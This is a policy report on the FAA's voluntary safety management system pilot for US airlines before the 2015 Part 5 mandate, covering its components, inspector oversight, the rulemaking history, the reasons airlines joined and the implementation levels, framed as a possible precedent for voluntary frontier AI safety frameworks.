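# Voluntary safety management systems at US airlines before the FAA's 2015 mandate, and what they suggest for frontier AI

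## What is a safety management system, and how does the FAA oversee airlines?

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation-wide set of processes for finding hazards, assessing and controlling their risk, and checking that the controls work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies and inspects US airlines, let companies build these systems voluntarily in a pilot project from 2007. In January 2015 it published a rule, Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, that made them compulsory for airlines. "Airlines" here means companies certified to fly under Part 121 of the same title, which covers scheduled and large charter carriers. There were about 90 in 2012, of which a third had ten or fewer aeroplanes and a tenth had more than 270.

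The period before the FAA's 2015 mandate, when safety management systems (SMSs) were voluntary for US airlines, is a possible precedent for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some AI developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the severe risks they assess, the thresholds they use, and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. To judge the comparison, it helps to know what an SMS consists of and what an FAA inspector does with one.

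### The four components

In the FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), the final rule that created Part 5, the work of an SMS falls into four components:

1. Safety policy. The airline writes down its safety objectives and commits resources to them. It also sets out how employees report hazards, what behaviour leads to discipline, and what happens in an emergency.
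2. Safety risk management. The airline studies a system, identifies the hazards in it, rates their risk and designs controls. It must do this for any new or revised system, for any new operating procedure, and whenever its own monitoring turns up a new hazard or a control that does not work.
3. Safety assurance. The airline monitors and audits its operations, investigates incidents and runs a confidential reporting system for employees, to see whether the controls work and whether new hazards have appeared.
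4. Safety promotion. The airline trains its people for their part in all this, tells them about the hazards that bear on their jobs, and explains why it has changed a procedure.

Part 5 makes one person at each airline, the accountable executive, answerable for the whole SMS. This person has final authority over the airline's flying, controls its money and staff, and is ultimately responsible for its safety performance. Several companies and trade groups objected. The Air Transport Association, which represented the large airlines, wanted a safety manager to be responsible for implementing the SMS. The FAA kept the requirement, arguing that it involves top management in safety oversight. This makes sense because a safety manager who finds a hazard often cannot pay to remove it.

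The FAA's 2015 rule defined a hazard as "a condition that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an aircraft accident". Risk is the combination of how severe the hazard's potential effect would be and how likely it is. Most companies that commented on the definition of a hazard had asked for a narrow one, and the FAA adopted one. It left out payroll and advertising, which are still outside the system, and anything that could lead only to a minor incident. The current text, *Safety Management Systems* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of the regulations), also covers incidents.

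Part 5 prescribes few methods. For instance, an airline must have a process for deciding which risks are acceptable, but the FAA does not specify what that process should be. A carrier with eight aeroplanes can use a spreadsheet and a meeting, while a large one will have standing committees in every division.

### One report, from complaint to check

In a small example from the FAA's 2015 rule, an airline discovers, perhaps from employee reports, that its procedure for loading data into the flight management computer is confusing. (Pilots enter the route, the aircraft's weight and similar figures into this computer, which uses them to guide the flight.) The FAA adds only that the airline might then change the procedure, or its training and checking, so the details and ratings below are illustrative. The steps come from Part 5 and from the FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service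 Providers* (2015), an advisory circular (guidance document) published the same day as the rule.

Suppose several crews file reports. The airline first describes the system: who enters which figures, from which document, when before departure, and on which types of aircraft. This usually reveals the hazard, which here might be that the procedure makes it easy to type the aircraft's weight without fuel into the box for its total weight.

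Next comes the risk. Severity and likelihood describe the accident that might follow, the FAA cautions, and not the hazard itself. Crews may find the procedure confusing every day, but what needs a rating is the outcome. If the computer has too low a weight, the crew may try to lift off too slowly and scrape the tail along the runway. The airline looks at its own records and at other airlines' experience, and asks people who know the aircraft. Then it places the outcome on a matrix. This one is illustrative, like the ratings:

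| How often the accident might happen | Minor damage | Substantial damage or serious injury | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | Senior manager decides | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Every few years | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Once in several decades | Acceptable | Senior manager decides | Unacceptable |
| Not expected in the airline's lifetime | Acceptable | Acceptable | Senior manager decides |

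The airline judges that a tail scrape would cause substantial damage and might happen every few years. That risk is unacceptable without a control, so the airline rewrites the procedure to have one pilot enter the weight and the other read it back against the loading document. It also adds this check to simulator training.

Before adopting the new procedure, the airline must judge whether the risk would be acceptable with the control in place and whether the control would create a new hazard. A read-back takes time in a busy cockpit, so crews might rush another task. Suppose the airline expects a tail scrape once in several decades with the read-back. This remaining risk is called the residual risk, and on this matrix a senior manager has to accept it. Under the FAA's guidance, that manager should be someone who runs the operation concerned, such as the director of operations, though the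 largest decisions may require the accountable executive.

The next step is safety assurance. Six months later, the airline reviews new reports and audits, finds that wrong weights still turn up, and investigates why. If crews are skipping the read-back, the control may be sound, and the airline corrects the behaviour, perhaps with retraining. If crews are doing the read-back and still missing the error, the control is inadequate, and the airline returns to risk management to redesign it.

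The FAA acknowledges that risk analysis in airline operations often rests on expert opinion, and it lets each airline set its own scales for severity and likelihood. Two airlines could rate the same confusing procedure differently and both comply with Part 5. Trade groups asked the FAA to define an "acceptable level of safety", because otherwise individual inspectors would define it. The FAA answered that airlines should use the existing regulations as the baseline. This sets a minimum but gives inspectors little help with hazards that no regulation covers.

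### Certificates and inspectors

An airline needs an FAA certificate to fly, and the FAA attaches operations specifications that list what the airline may do. An applicant must first show that its processes are well designed. According to the FAA's *Completing the Certification Process*, the design must meet both the literal requirements and the intent of the regulations before the agency assesses how the processes perform.

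After that, the airline deals with its oversight office, the FAA field office and inspectors responsible for its certificate. (The FAA calls this a certificate management office or team.) The inspectors belong to a branch called Flight Standards. It had about 4,000 inspectors in 2014, according to *Aviation Safety* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They also oversee repair stations and other certificate holders.

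The traditional work of FAA inspectors is to check whether a company does what the regulations require. Mechanics, for example, must use methods acceptable to the FAA. Under the FAA's inspector guidance, a mechanic who tightens bolts by feel, without a calibrated torque wrench, does not meet that standard. An inspector who knows the trade can determine this on the spot in the hangar.

Airlines also regularly send the FAA documents, and the agency can consent to them in two ways, approval or acceptance. *General Technical Administrative* (2020), a chapter of the FAA's handbook for inspectors, explains the difference. Approval is explicit. The inspector reviews the proposal and, if necessary, watches a demonstration, and then the FAA issues a letter, a stamp or an operations specification. Training programmes and cockpit checklists need approval. Acceptance means that the FAA has no objection,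 which it can show by sending a letter or by taking no action.

Part 5 required the FAA to approve an airline's implementation plan, its schedule for building the SMS, but only to accept the SMS itself. The FAA reasoned that airlines had to be able to change their SMS as their operations changed, without waiting for permission each time, but that the agency needed more control over the plan to make sure airlines built the system on time. Pinnacle Airlines, a regional carrier, argued that plans also change constantly and should not need approval, but the FAA rejected this argument.

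The FAA gave its strongest form of approval to a schedule for completing the system. Inspectors would then judge how well the finished system worked by watching it in use.

### What changes for the inspector

GAO used information from the FAA and its Canadian counterpart, Transport Canada, to compare the older approach with an SMS. Under the older approach, the airline builds the regulations into its procedures, and the inspector checks that it complies. Under an SMS, the airline also looks for risks that regulations may not cover, and the inspector evaluates whether the airline is actually using its risk management processes.

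In the flight management computer example, a compliance inspector would check whether the airline's manual contains a procedure for loading the data and whether crews follow it. An inspector looking at the SMS would check what happened to the crews' reports, whether anyone worked out what accident could follow, and what the likelihood estimate was based on. The inspector would also check whether the manager who accepted the remaining risk had the authority to do so, and whether the airline went back to see if the read-back worked.

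An inspector can answer some of those questions from the records that Part 5 requires the airline to keep. The airline must keep the output of risk management for as long as the control stays relevant, and the output of safety assurance for at least five years. An inspector can therefore readily catch an airline that skipped a step, but it is much harder to catch one that completed every step and judged badly. To do that, the inspector needs their own view of the hazard and enough confidence to press it against the people who run the operation.

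Judging how well an airline manages risk takes a different skill from knowing the regulations. It is also separate from the airline's own skill at managing risk. An inspector may fail to recognize that an airline manages risk well, or may notice that its tidy paperwork hides poor risk management.

Inspectors still check compliance and keep their enforcement powers. Under the FAA's current handbook chapter, *Safety Management System* (2026), they also rate how mature an airline's SMS is, so that the agency can send staff where they are most needed. Inspectors may not use the rating to decide whether an airline can expand.

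### The rules underneath

An SMS adds to the binding technical rules and replaces none of them. In its first circular on the subject, *Introduction to Safety Management Systems for Air Operators* (2006), the FAA encouraged airlines to build an SMS but wrote that these systems "in no way substitute for regulatory compliance". Part 5 made this law by requiring an airline's SMS to ensure that the airline complies with the existing aviation regulations.

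So an airline that misses a mandatory maintenance inspection cannot defend itself by showing that its risk matrix rated the risk as low. The FAA now explicitly tells inspectors that an airline may not substitute its own acceptance of a risk for compliance, or use its SMS to delay compliance.

An SMS can also lead to binding duties. Airlines must keep an operations manual and follow the procedures in it, so if an airline adds the new read-back to its manual, that airline, but no other, has to follow it. To require the same control at every airline, the FAA has to make a new rule, with public notice and comment.

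### What airlines already had

Few airlines had to build a safety management system from scratch, because four voluntary programmes were already in use. These programmes rely on people sharing information that could get them into trouble.

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) collects safety reports from employees. It began with pilots and flight engineers, and some airlines later opened it to flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics. The FAA said in its 2015 rule that about two-thirds of airlines had an ASAP. Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses data that aircraft record on routine flights. The airline removes the crew's identities, and an agreement with the pilots' organisation limits how it may use the data. Forty-one airlines had a FOQA programme. The international standard for larger aeroplanes includes a flight-data programme, but the FAA left FOQA out of Part 5,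 partly because older aircraft would have needed expensive changes.

In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and note the crew's errors and how the crew handles them. Under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP), an airline that finds it has broken a rule tells the FAA and corrects the problem. The FAA encouraged airlines to keep using the VDRP for violations they found through their SMS.

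Three of these programmes produce information about what happens in daily operations, and the fourth deals with rule-breaking the airline has already found. They fit into safety assurance, and the FAA let airlines count existing programmes such as ASAP towards that component of Part 5. Safety risk management was less familiar. The FAA warned in its circular that airlines new to SMS had probably not designed their operations with any such process, so they might lack formal controls to check. In 2014, half of the 20 organisations GAO interviewed named risk management as the hardest component to put in place. Only five of those were airlines, and GAO did not pick them as a representative sample, so the figure is weak evidence at best.

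## Why did the FAA begin with volunteers, and why did airlines join?

The FAA started its pilot project in 2007, when an international deadline was approaching and it had no rule of its own. In August 2010 Congress ordered it to make safety management systems compulsory. That November, 26 of the 90 airlines were in the project, and by January 2012, 72 were. The order from Congress probably explains much of that growth, but airlines had other reasons to join.

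### A deadline without a rule

In March 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, changed its standard for international airline flights. Member states agreed to require their airlines to have an SMS from January 1, 2009, according to the FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Part 121 Certificate Holders* (2010), the proposal that later became Part 5. The standard bound governments, so US airlines would have no legal duty to adopt an SMS until the FAA wrote a rule.

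The FAA published its first circular on safety management systems in June 2006 and argued for them partly on financial grounds. It expected air traffic to grow while resources shrank, and it called the government's ability to manage safety by intensive direct intervention "questionable at best". It also told companies that operators abroad and in other industries had gained financially from these systems.

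The next push came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend rules but not make them. In October 2004 two pilots were flying a Pinnacle Airlines jet without passengers from Little Rock to Minneapolis when they stalled it at high altitude. Both engines stopped, and the aircraft crashed in Jefferson City, Missouri. The NTSB found that the pilots had deliberately departed from standard procedures, and that keeping crews to those procedures was the airline's responsibility. In January 2007 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require an SMS at every Part 121 airline.

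The FAA launched the pilot project that year. According to the FAA's 2015 rule, the project was meant to let operators work out how to implement an SMS, to develop oversight for it, and to give operators and the FAA experience. Starting with a pilot was sensible because a rule had to suit airlines of every size, and few people in the United States had seen an SMS at any of them. A pilot project also needed no public comment period or formal cost-benefit analysis, both of which later took years.

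Meanwhile, in 2008, the FAA sent airlines, training centres and repair stations a notice about the "coming implementation of SMS worldwide", with a reading list to help them prepare. The FAA fully endorsed the new standard in *U.S. Approach to Safety Management System (SMS) Implementation* (2008), a US paper for an ICAO regional meeting.

The United States still missed the deadline. On December 15, 2008, it filed a "difference", the formal notice by which a country tells ICAO that it does not meet a standard. The FAA said it had not formally begun to make a rule. Many others were late too. AeroSafety World (2008), the magazine of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, quoted an ICAO official's estimate that only about 10% of the world's airlines had a reasonably implemented SMS in November 2007. But Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom already required one. ICAO gave the United States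 more time without setting a new deadline, GAO reported in 2012.

### The committee, the crash and the statute

The FAA took its first formal step towards a rule on February 12, 2009, when it set up an advisory committee of airlines, maintenance organisations and manufacturers (*Safety Management System (SMS) Aviation Rulemaking Committee*, 2009). That night Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

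The victims' families campaigned for new safety laws, and Congress passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act, which was signed on August 1, 2010. Section 215 required the FAA to mandate an SMS at every Part 121 airline, with 90 days to propose a rule and 24 months to finish it. The website 3407 Memorial lists section 215 among the FAA's tasks. Work on SMS had begun before the crash, but it had no deadline until the act set one.

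In July 2009, between the crash and the Act, the FAA published an advance notice asking the public what a rule should look like. The notice covered repair stations and manufacturers as well as airlines, and drew 89 comments, seven of them from airlines. All seven airlines said they had an SMS or parts of one, and six reported good results, such as catching departures from the rules before an accident. But seven of 90 airlines is a small sample, and those that liked their systems had the most reason to comment.

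The advisory committee reported in March 2010. It wanted the US rule to follow ICAO's framework closely, so that foreign regulators would accept a US company's SMS. It asked the FAA to let companies build on their existing programmes, to protect safety data from disclosure, and to begin with airlines, which had the most experience. It also suggested that the FAA consider an alternative to a general mandate, such as continuing the voluntary programme for companies that fly internationally.

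Congress removed that alternative for airlines five months later. Yet on August 12, 2010, eleven days after the Act, the FAA published a revised circular that still described an SMS as voluntary. This was legally correct because Congress had given the order to the FAA, not to the airlines. The rule the FAA proposed on November 5 drew on the revised circular, so airlines in the pilot project were already working from something close to the eventual requirements.

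### Why the rule was late

The final rule was due by July 30, 2012. The FAA published it on January 8, 2015, almost two and a half years late. FAA officials told GAO that the delay was caused by a long review inside the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent agency, and by the difficulty of the benefit-cost analysis that a major rule requires.

The August 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191 illustrates the second cause. The crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. In its 2010 proposal, the FAA argued that an SMS might have prevented the accident. Cockpit audits and employee reports could have shown that crews were neglecting procedures, and the airline could then have added a check that the aircraft was on the right runway. To count this as a benefit, the FAA had to estimate how likely the airline would have been to find and fix the problem. If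 airlines had since adopted a similar check for other reasons, the FAA could count only part of the value. If an airport's SMS might also have prevented the accident, the FAA had to divide the benefit between two rules.

These judgements changed the number of airline accidents over ten years that the FAA thought an SMS could have mitigated, from 172 in the proposal to 123 in the final rule, after comments. The FAA then estimated the rule's benefits at $205 million to $472 million over ten years and its costs at $224 million, excluding what airlines would spend on fixing the hazards they found. Even with that spending excluded, the low estimate of benefits was less than the costs.

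Government review of the draft rule was also slow. The FAA's draft reached the Office of the Secretary of Transportation in April 2012, and the FAA got it back in March 2013 and resubmitted it that June. It didn't reach the White House budget office until May 2014. The rule took effect in March 2015 and gave airlines three years to comply. An airline that joined the pilot project in 2007 could have spent almost eight years in the voluntary phase.

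### Who joined

The FAA also ran pilot programs for other parts of the industry, where far fewer companies built an SMS. The table uses GAO's figures for spring 2014.

| Segment | Companies or airports | Took part in a pilot | Building an SMS in 2014 | Prospect of a rule in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 83 | 77 | 77 | Final rule expected that September, by order of Congress |
| Airports | 545 | 31 | About 9 | Proposed in 2010, then sent back for redrafting |
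| Manufacturers | About 3,000 | 11 | About 6 | Under study by a committee |
| Repair stations | More than 4,700 | At least 15 | 15 at most | FAA undecided |

The airline figure slightly overstates the airlines' progress, because 58 of the 77 were still in the first two of the project's four stages. The repair station figure is probably too high. GAO interviewed five stations that were supposed to be in the pilot, and four had stopped or never started. One said that the FAA had not answered its questions about policy changes or commented on its gap analysis, which compares a station's existing practices with what an SMS requires.

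The table shows that 93% of airlines were building an SMS when a rule was close, compared with fewer than 2% of everyone else when it was not. These percentages alone can't establish that the approaching rule explains the gap, because the segments differ in too many other ways.

Airlines, airports and repair stations could volunteer, but the FAA chose the manufacturers, aiming for a mix of sizes and products. It planned for 10 to 12 manufacturers, though the aviation lawyer Dickstein (2011) warned in *FAA begins SMS manufacturing pilot project* that budget cuts might reduce this to five or six. Eleven took part, which reflects how many places the FAA had and doesn't measure how many manufacturers wanted one. According to the FAA's *External SMS Efforts*, the airport pilot studies had fixed end dates, and the last was open only to airports that had been in an earlier one.

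The segments also differ in size and resources. Most of the 4,700 repair stations are much smaller than an airline. Officials at smaller airports told GAO that an airport wanting to start an SMS may have no one to run it.

Comparing only the larger organisations partly avoids this problem. FAA officials said that the nine airports building an SMS were among the nation's largest. The FAA classed 29 airports as large hubs at the time, so even if all nine were large hubs, fewer than a third of that group were taking part. Large hubs have budgets and staff that many small airlines lack, so size alone is unlikely to explain why airlines were so far ahead.

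### Did airlines join because a rule was coming?

The timing suggests that many airlines joined because they expected a mandate. At least 46 joined between November 2010 and January 2012, after Congress had ordered a rule and the FAA had published a draft. Another 26 had joined in the previous three years, when the only signs of a mandate were the ICAO standard, the NTSB's recommendation and the FAA's own notices.

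Joining the project also had advantages over waiting for the rule. GAO noted in 2012 that participants got direct help from FAA officials and a more relaxed timetable than the rule was likely to allow. Joining did not exempt them from the rule, however. The Air Transport Association, Delta and others asked the FAA to count participants' systems as compliant, or at least to give them credit for their progress. The FAA refused because the pilot project's framework might differ from the final rule, but it let airlines with a validated implementation plan submit a shorter analysis covering only the differences. Starting early therefore saved work later, but airlines could not be sure how much until the final rule came out.

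This uncertainty can also make companies wait. Two of the 20 organisations that GAO interviewed in 2014 did not want to go further until the rule was final, because they might have to redo their work. FAA officials and industry representatives suspected that many airports, manufacturers and repair stations were waiting for the same reason. Their suspicion fits what happened with airports. Like airlines, airports had a proposed rule in late 2010, but Congress had set no deadline for theirs. In December 2012 the FAA announced that it would revise the airport proposal and ask for comments again, so an airport that started early could easily have built a system that did not fit the revised rule.

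Airlines seem to have joined because a rule was coming soon, they could not avoid it, and they could largely predict what it would require. But the project was also getting older at the time, airlines could learn from those already in it, and the FAA had just revised its guidance, all of which weakens this explanation. Some airlines would surely have joined in 2011 without section 215, but nobody can say how many.

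### Foreign regulators

An airline that flies abroad needs permission from the countries it flies to, and after January 2009 those countries could in principle ask whether it had an SMS. The FAA wrote in its 2010 proposal that the pilot project let airlines show their commitment to international standards. Being able to show this was probably of some value to the airlines that joined early.

Volunteering was worth less to airlines than it might have been, because the FAA had no authorised procedure for approving or accepting an SMS, as AIN's *FAA Seeks More Time On Safety Management Plan* (2009) reported in the month of the deadline. The agency was also talking to other countries about accepting the US "difference", its formal notice that US rules departed from the international standard. If they agreed, a US airline could keep flying there without an SMS.

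The surge also came too late for this pressure to explain it. The pressure should have been greatest around January 2009, but most airlines joined two or three years later, after ICAO had given the United States an open-ended extension. Foreign recognition may have motivated some of the first 26 airlines, but it is a weak explanation for why the other 46 or more joined.

### Safety departments and free software

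Airlines needed to add less than most organisations to build a safety management system. The law already required each to have a director of safety and a system for monitoring its maintenance programme, and many also ran voluntary reporting and flight-data programmes. Larger airlines had the most to build on. Of the 30 with more than 50 aeroplanes, 22 had a flight-data programme, including seven of the eight largest passenger airlines. Of the other 60, only 19 did.

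Existing safety departments help explain which airlines made progress. In June 2012, more than 90% of airlines were in the pilot project, but GAO found that most small ones had not yet begun implementing anything. The departments don't explain when airlines joined, because they already existed in 2007.

The FAA also gave airlines free software, the Web-Based Application Tool (WBAT). It had started as a system for handling employee reports, and the FAA added modules for audits and risk management, and one that guided an airline through its gap analysis and implementation plan. With the airline's permission, FAA staff could read the draft plan online and comment on it. About 64 airlines used WBAT, 55 of them for the pilot project.

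Most participants used the software, but that doesn't show it persuaded them to join, because an airline that had already decided to join would naturally take a free tool over one it had to buy. Software was also only part of the cost. Of GAO's 20 organisations, 14 had trained staff, 10 had bought computer systems and seven had hired people. Even direct funding did not always lead airports to build a system. Federal grants paid for SMS plans at 22 of them, but only about nine airports were building a system in 2014.

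### The 2012 data-protection law

An SMS creates a written record of what a company thinks might go wrong. Companies feared that journalists would obtain this record through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request federal records, or that lawyers would use it against them after an accident.

One airport gave GAO an example. Federal rules allow holes up to three inches deep in airport pavement. Suppose an employee reports a shallower hole through the SMS, and the airport decides that the risk is acceptable and the repair can wait. The hole may be harmless to an airliner but dangerous to a small private aircraft. If a small aircraft hits it and crashes, the airport has a document, which might not exist without an SMS, showing that it knew about the hole and chose not to fix it.

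The FAA's 2010 proposal dealt with part of this problem by requiring airlines only to make their SMS records available for inspection, not to send in data. Data protection was also one reason the FAA kept the employee-reporting and flight-data programmes voluntary, although Congress had told it to consider requiring them. The regulation protecting data from these programmes covered only information that companies gave voluntarily, so a mandate would have removed the protection, and employees might then have reported less.

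In February 2012 Congress went further and barred the FAA from releasing reports and data that a company voluntarily submits to it for developing and running an SMS (49 U.S.C. § 44735). The FAA explained in its 2015 rule that the law does not protect records a company must keep under other regulations, such as crew training records, and does not bind other government bodies that receive the information. The law also does not necessarily keep documents out of a civil lawsuit, where the airline has to ask the court for protection. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, had opposed going beyond the existing FOIA protections because stronger ones could make it harder to gather evidence.

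The law protecting safety data came too late to have drawn in most of the airlines. President Obama signed it on February 14, 2012, and 72 airlines were already in the pilot project by January 11. Some may have expected the law, since the advisory committee had asked for protection in 2010. Concern continued after it passed. In 2014, 16 of the 20 organisations GAO consulted still named data protection as a challenge.

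The federal statute protecting safety data may have had more effect on how much airlines were willing to show the FAA after joining than on whether they joined. It does not override the state disclosure laws that cover most airports, which belong to states, cities or other public bodies. This gives airports another reason to hold back and makes the comparison with airlines harder to interpret. Airports lacked both a firm deadline and full data protection, and either gap could explain their low numbers.

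### How voluntary was it?

The pilot project was legally voluntary throughout. No FAA rule required an airline to have an SMS until Part 5 took effect in March 2015, and in 2014 six of the 83 airlines were still not building one.

Before August 2010, an airline could reasonably doubt that an SMS rule would come soon or apply to everyone. The FAA had not yet proposed one, and its own advisers had raised the option of a voluntary programme for international carriers. After section 215 was enacted that month, any airline that meant to stay in business would need an SMS. It could still choose whether to start early with the FAA's help or later against a legal deadline.

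The useful figure for estimating how many companies will adopt a safety system voluntarily is therefore the 26 airlines in November 2010, not the 77 in 2014. Even 26 is generous, because some of those airlines may have joined in the three months after the Act, and all of them had heard from the FAA that SMS was coming.

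## How did the pilot project work?

An airline in the pilot project built its SMS in four levels: planning, reactive processes, proactive processes and continuous improvement. Participants spoke of "exiting" a level, which meant satisfying the FAA that the level's work was done.

Only nine companies took part in the project's proof-of-concept phase, according to AVweb's *Flight Options, FAA Partner On Safety Management System*. The largest was Flight Options, which ran a fleet of business jets that its customers partly owned. Throughout the project, companies like this went through the same levels as Part 121 airlines.

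One of the fuller accounts from a participant is *Small Airline, Big Changes* (Wittenmyer, 2012), about Miami Air International, a small charter airline. Wittenmyer helped the airline's director of safety with the project part time. The account is the company's own and is favourable, but it includes some of the difficulties.

### Level one: finding the gaps

Level one began with a commitment from top management to provide the resources for the whole system. At Miami Air, chief executive Ross Fischer decided that the airline would volunteer and gave the director of safety a small budget.

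The airline then mapped what each department did, who could change its procedures, and who could accept a risk on its behalf. In its 2015 circular, which kept the four levels as a recommended method, the FAA estimated that this would take a small company a few days and a large one a month or more.

The airline then did the gap analysis. The FAA's 2010 circular had broken an SMS down into numbered expectations, each worded as far as possible as a single requirement so that an auditor could check it. The airline went through these expectations and recorded what it already did. It did not have to duplicate existing programmes or rearrange them under the FAA's headings. For example, an airline could list its ASAP under employee reporting, but it still had a gap if only pilots could file reports.

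Miami Air's safety department answered the questions it could and passed the rest to other departments. Many answers that the airline thought acceptable fell short of what the FAA wanted. Derek Cheatham, an FAA mentor, held frequent "calibration meetings" where he challenged the answers and pointed out what was missing. Companies don't often publish their own shortcomings, so this is fairly good evidence that Miami Air would have rated itself too generously if it had worked alone.

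The gaps became tasks in the implementation plan. To exit level one, Miami Air had to complete the gap analysis, draw up a timeline and schedule a review with the FAA's SMS Program Office. If the FAA was satisfied, it validated the plan. By January 2012 the FAA had validated plans from 17 of the 72 airlines then in the project. It found that completing a plan and getting it through review took about a year on average.

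### Levels two to four: building the system

At level two, the reactive level, the airline built basic risk management and safety assurance processes and applied them to its existing operation. The confusing procedure for loading the flight management computer would have come up at this level, after crews reported it. The airline needed a way to collect and analyse such reports, and a system for tracking each correction until it was finished.

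Miami Air found this harder than the planning. It had to produce a risk matrix, a flowchart of its risk management process and a set of safety objectives. It rewrote large parts of its manuals and added a new one setting out who was responsible for what in the SMS. In February 2011 it hired a full-time analyst to manage the project. It also bought software to keep its manuals consistent with each other and took on two interns to convert them to the new format.

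The airline asked its people to do only two completely new things. Every employee had to learn to report safety concerns through the FAA's software, WBAT, and managers had to write down the results of their risk assessments. Wittenmyer maintained that managers had always dealt with hazards promptly, but they had rarely documented what they did. If a hazard came up again, the airline relied on the people who had handled it last time still working there.

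By October 2012, the airline still had to show that all of this worked together. According to the FAA, planning should take about a year and level two typically another year, but Miami Air seems to have needed three years or more for both.

At level three, the airline applied risk management to planned changes, such as new aircraft and new procedures, before making them. For example, before introducing a new type of aircraft, it would study how crews would load its computer rather than wait for complaints. By the end of the level, the airline had to have every required component documented, demonstrated and operating, according to GAO. The FAA regarded this as a fully functional SMS.

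An airline at level four had to have verified that its processes were effective, and had to keep monitoring and improving them. It was supposed to stay at this level for as long as it operated.

It is much harder to show that an SMS is effective than to show that it exists. Under the FAA's 2015 circular, an SMS process counted as implemented once the airline had published the manuals for it, trained the people, and put the hardware and software in place, and the oversight office had validated it. An airline could meet that test with a process that missed its most serious hazards. The FAA probably used a similar test in the pilot project. If so, exiting level two or three was good evidence that an airline had put SMS processes in place, but weaker evidence that it used them well.

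### Who judged the airline

GAO reported that Flight Standards officials generally worked with each airline to determine its level. This does not show how much of the judging was done by the airline's own inspectors and how much by specialists at headquarters.

FAA headquarters seems to have had a large part in the pilot project. The Program Office that reviewed Miami Air's exit from level one was in Washington, although Wittenmyer also credited the airline's local inspectors with helping. In its 2015 rule, the FAA wrote only that many oversight offices had "been exposed to" implementation plans through the pilot project. Reading a plan gives an inspector some useful practice, but much less than having to decide whether a working system is any good.

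The division of labour is clearer in FAA's *Safety Management Systems (SMS)* (2015), a notice telling staff how to handle the plans that Part 5 required. The Program Office was responsible for training, guidance and national consistency. Its Implementation Support Team briefed inspectors and airlines and made suggestions to both. Most regional offices also had a contact who kept up with SMS developments. The oversight office analysed each plan and its manager approved it, but the Program Office had to review it first.

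These instructions were for mandatory plans, so they are only a rough guide to the pilot project. A central office makes sense when few people understand a subject, because the same specialists can hold every airline to a similar standard. But the specialists then get much of the practice, which leaves less for the inspectors who will oversee each airline for years.

### Newsletters, meetings and software

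The FAA published every participant's level in a monthly newsletter, so companies could see each other's progress. It also ran focus groups, provided some training, and made more room for SMS at InfoShare, its most important forum with the industry.

GAO interviewed 20 organisations in 2014, and 14 were pleased with how the FAA had worked with them. Three organisations wanted the FAA to encourage companies to share more of what they had learned. Two suggested opening the focus groups and similar bodies to more members, such as foreign airlines. Two wanted to send their staff to the same courses as FAA personnel, which could reduce disputes over what the requirements meant.

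For many airlines, the main practical help was WBAT, the free software described earlier. Fifty-five airlines used it for the pilot project, roughly three-quarters of the participants in early 2012. A contractor, Universal Technical Resource Services, developed the software and, according to Wittenmyer, added the module for tracking progress through an implementation plan after long discussions with Miami Air.

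At a WBAT conference in October 2011, the FAA announced that it was cutting the project's funding. By then, Miami Air was using WBAT for audits, incident reports, injury reports and its implementation plan. Fischer and others wrote to the FAA in protest, and the funding continued, though with fewer staff. In the 2015 rule, the FAA committed to supporting the software's basic services. The episode shows that small airlines had come to depend on a tool they did not pay for and could not easily replace.

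### Large, medium and small airlines

In its 2015 rule, the FAA drew on the pilot project to describe how airlines of different sizes might organise an SMS. The table summarises these descriptions.

| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes decisions | A committee in each division, usually under a senior vice president, and a company-wide committee that includes the most senior managers | Much the same as at a large airline | A committee that meets when needed |
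| Who does the daily work | Working groups of safety, quality and operating staff in each division, with a central flight safety organisation behind them | Staff under the director of safety | The director of safety, perhaps alone |
| How they keep the data | Automated systems, sometimes custom-built, with specialist IT staff | Usually a standard package from a supplier | A standard package, or spreadsheets at the smallest |

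Large airlines might have full-time auditors, while small ones often had pilots, mechanics or other operating staff do audits on top of their normal jobs. The director of safety would then look for trends across the results.

The FAA described what large airlines in the project typically did, but said only that an occasional committee "might be" enough for small ones. Miami Air called itself small but needed more than that. It had a director of safety, a full-time analyst and a committee with members from every department. An airline with a handful of aeroplanes could perhaps manage with less, but Miami Air's experience suggests that one person would struggle to do the work alone, at least while building the system.

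Two larger airlines described their experience much later, in Airport Improvement's *Safety Management Systems: Lessons from the Airline Sector* (2024). US Airways built its system one department at a time. Its safety department acted as facilitator, and each new department started from the previous one's template. Paul Morell, the airline's former vice president for safety, recalled that the process looked complicated at first, but many existing practices already met the requirements and only needed adapting and formalising.

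Republic Airways, a regional carrier, joined in 2011 with six operating certificates, which it eventually merged into one. Each merger brought together different procedures for the same task, and the airline did a small risk assessment to choose between them. It also reviewed its entire 58-volume set of manuals. These risk assessments are a good example of level-three work because the airline was assessing a change before making it. The FAA accepted Republic's SMS six years after the airline started, which would be 2017, when Part 5 was already in force.

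Neither account is independent. Morell now works for ProDIGIQ, which sells SMS software, and Republic helped develop one of ProDIGIQ's products. Managers looking back on a project they led also have little reason to dwell on what went badly. Still, all three airlines reported that much of the work was writing down and connecting things they already did. That is believable, because they were admitting that their earlier safety work was poorly documented.

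### How far airlines had got by 2014

In March 2014, seven years after the project began, 58 of the 77 participating airlines were at level one or two. Ten were at level three, where an airline applies risk management to planned changes, and nine were at level four, continuous improvement.

Late joining explains much of this. At least 51 of the airlines had joined after November 2010, so they had been in the project for three years and four months at most. Airlines typically planned to complete their SMS within three years, and preparing and validating the plan took about a year. If the three years ran from validation, an airline that joined in early 2011 would not have finished until early 2015.

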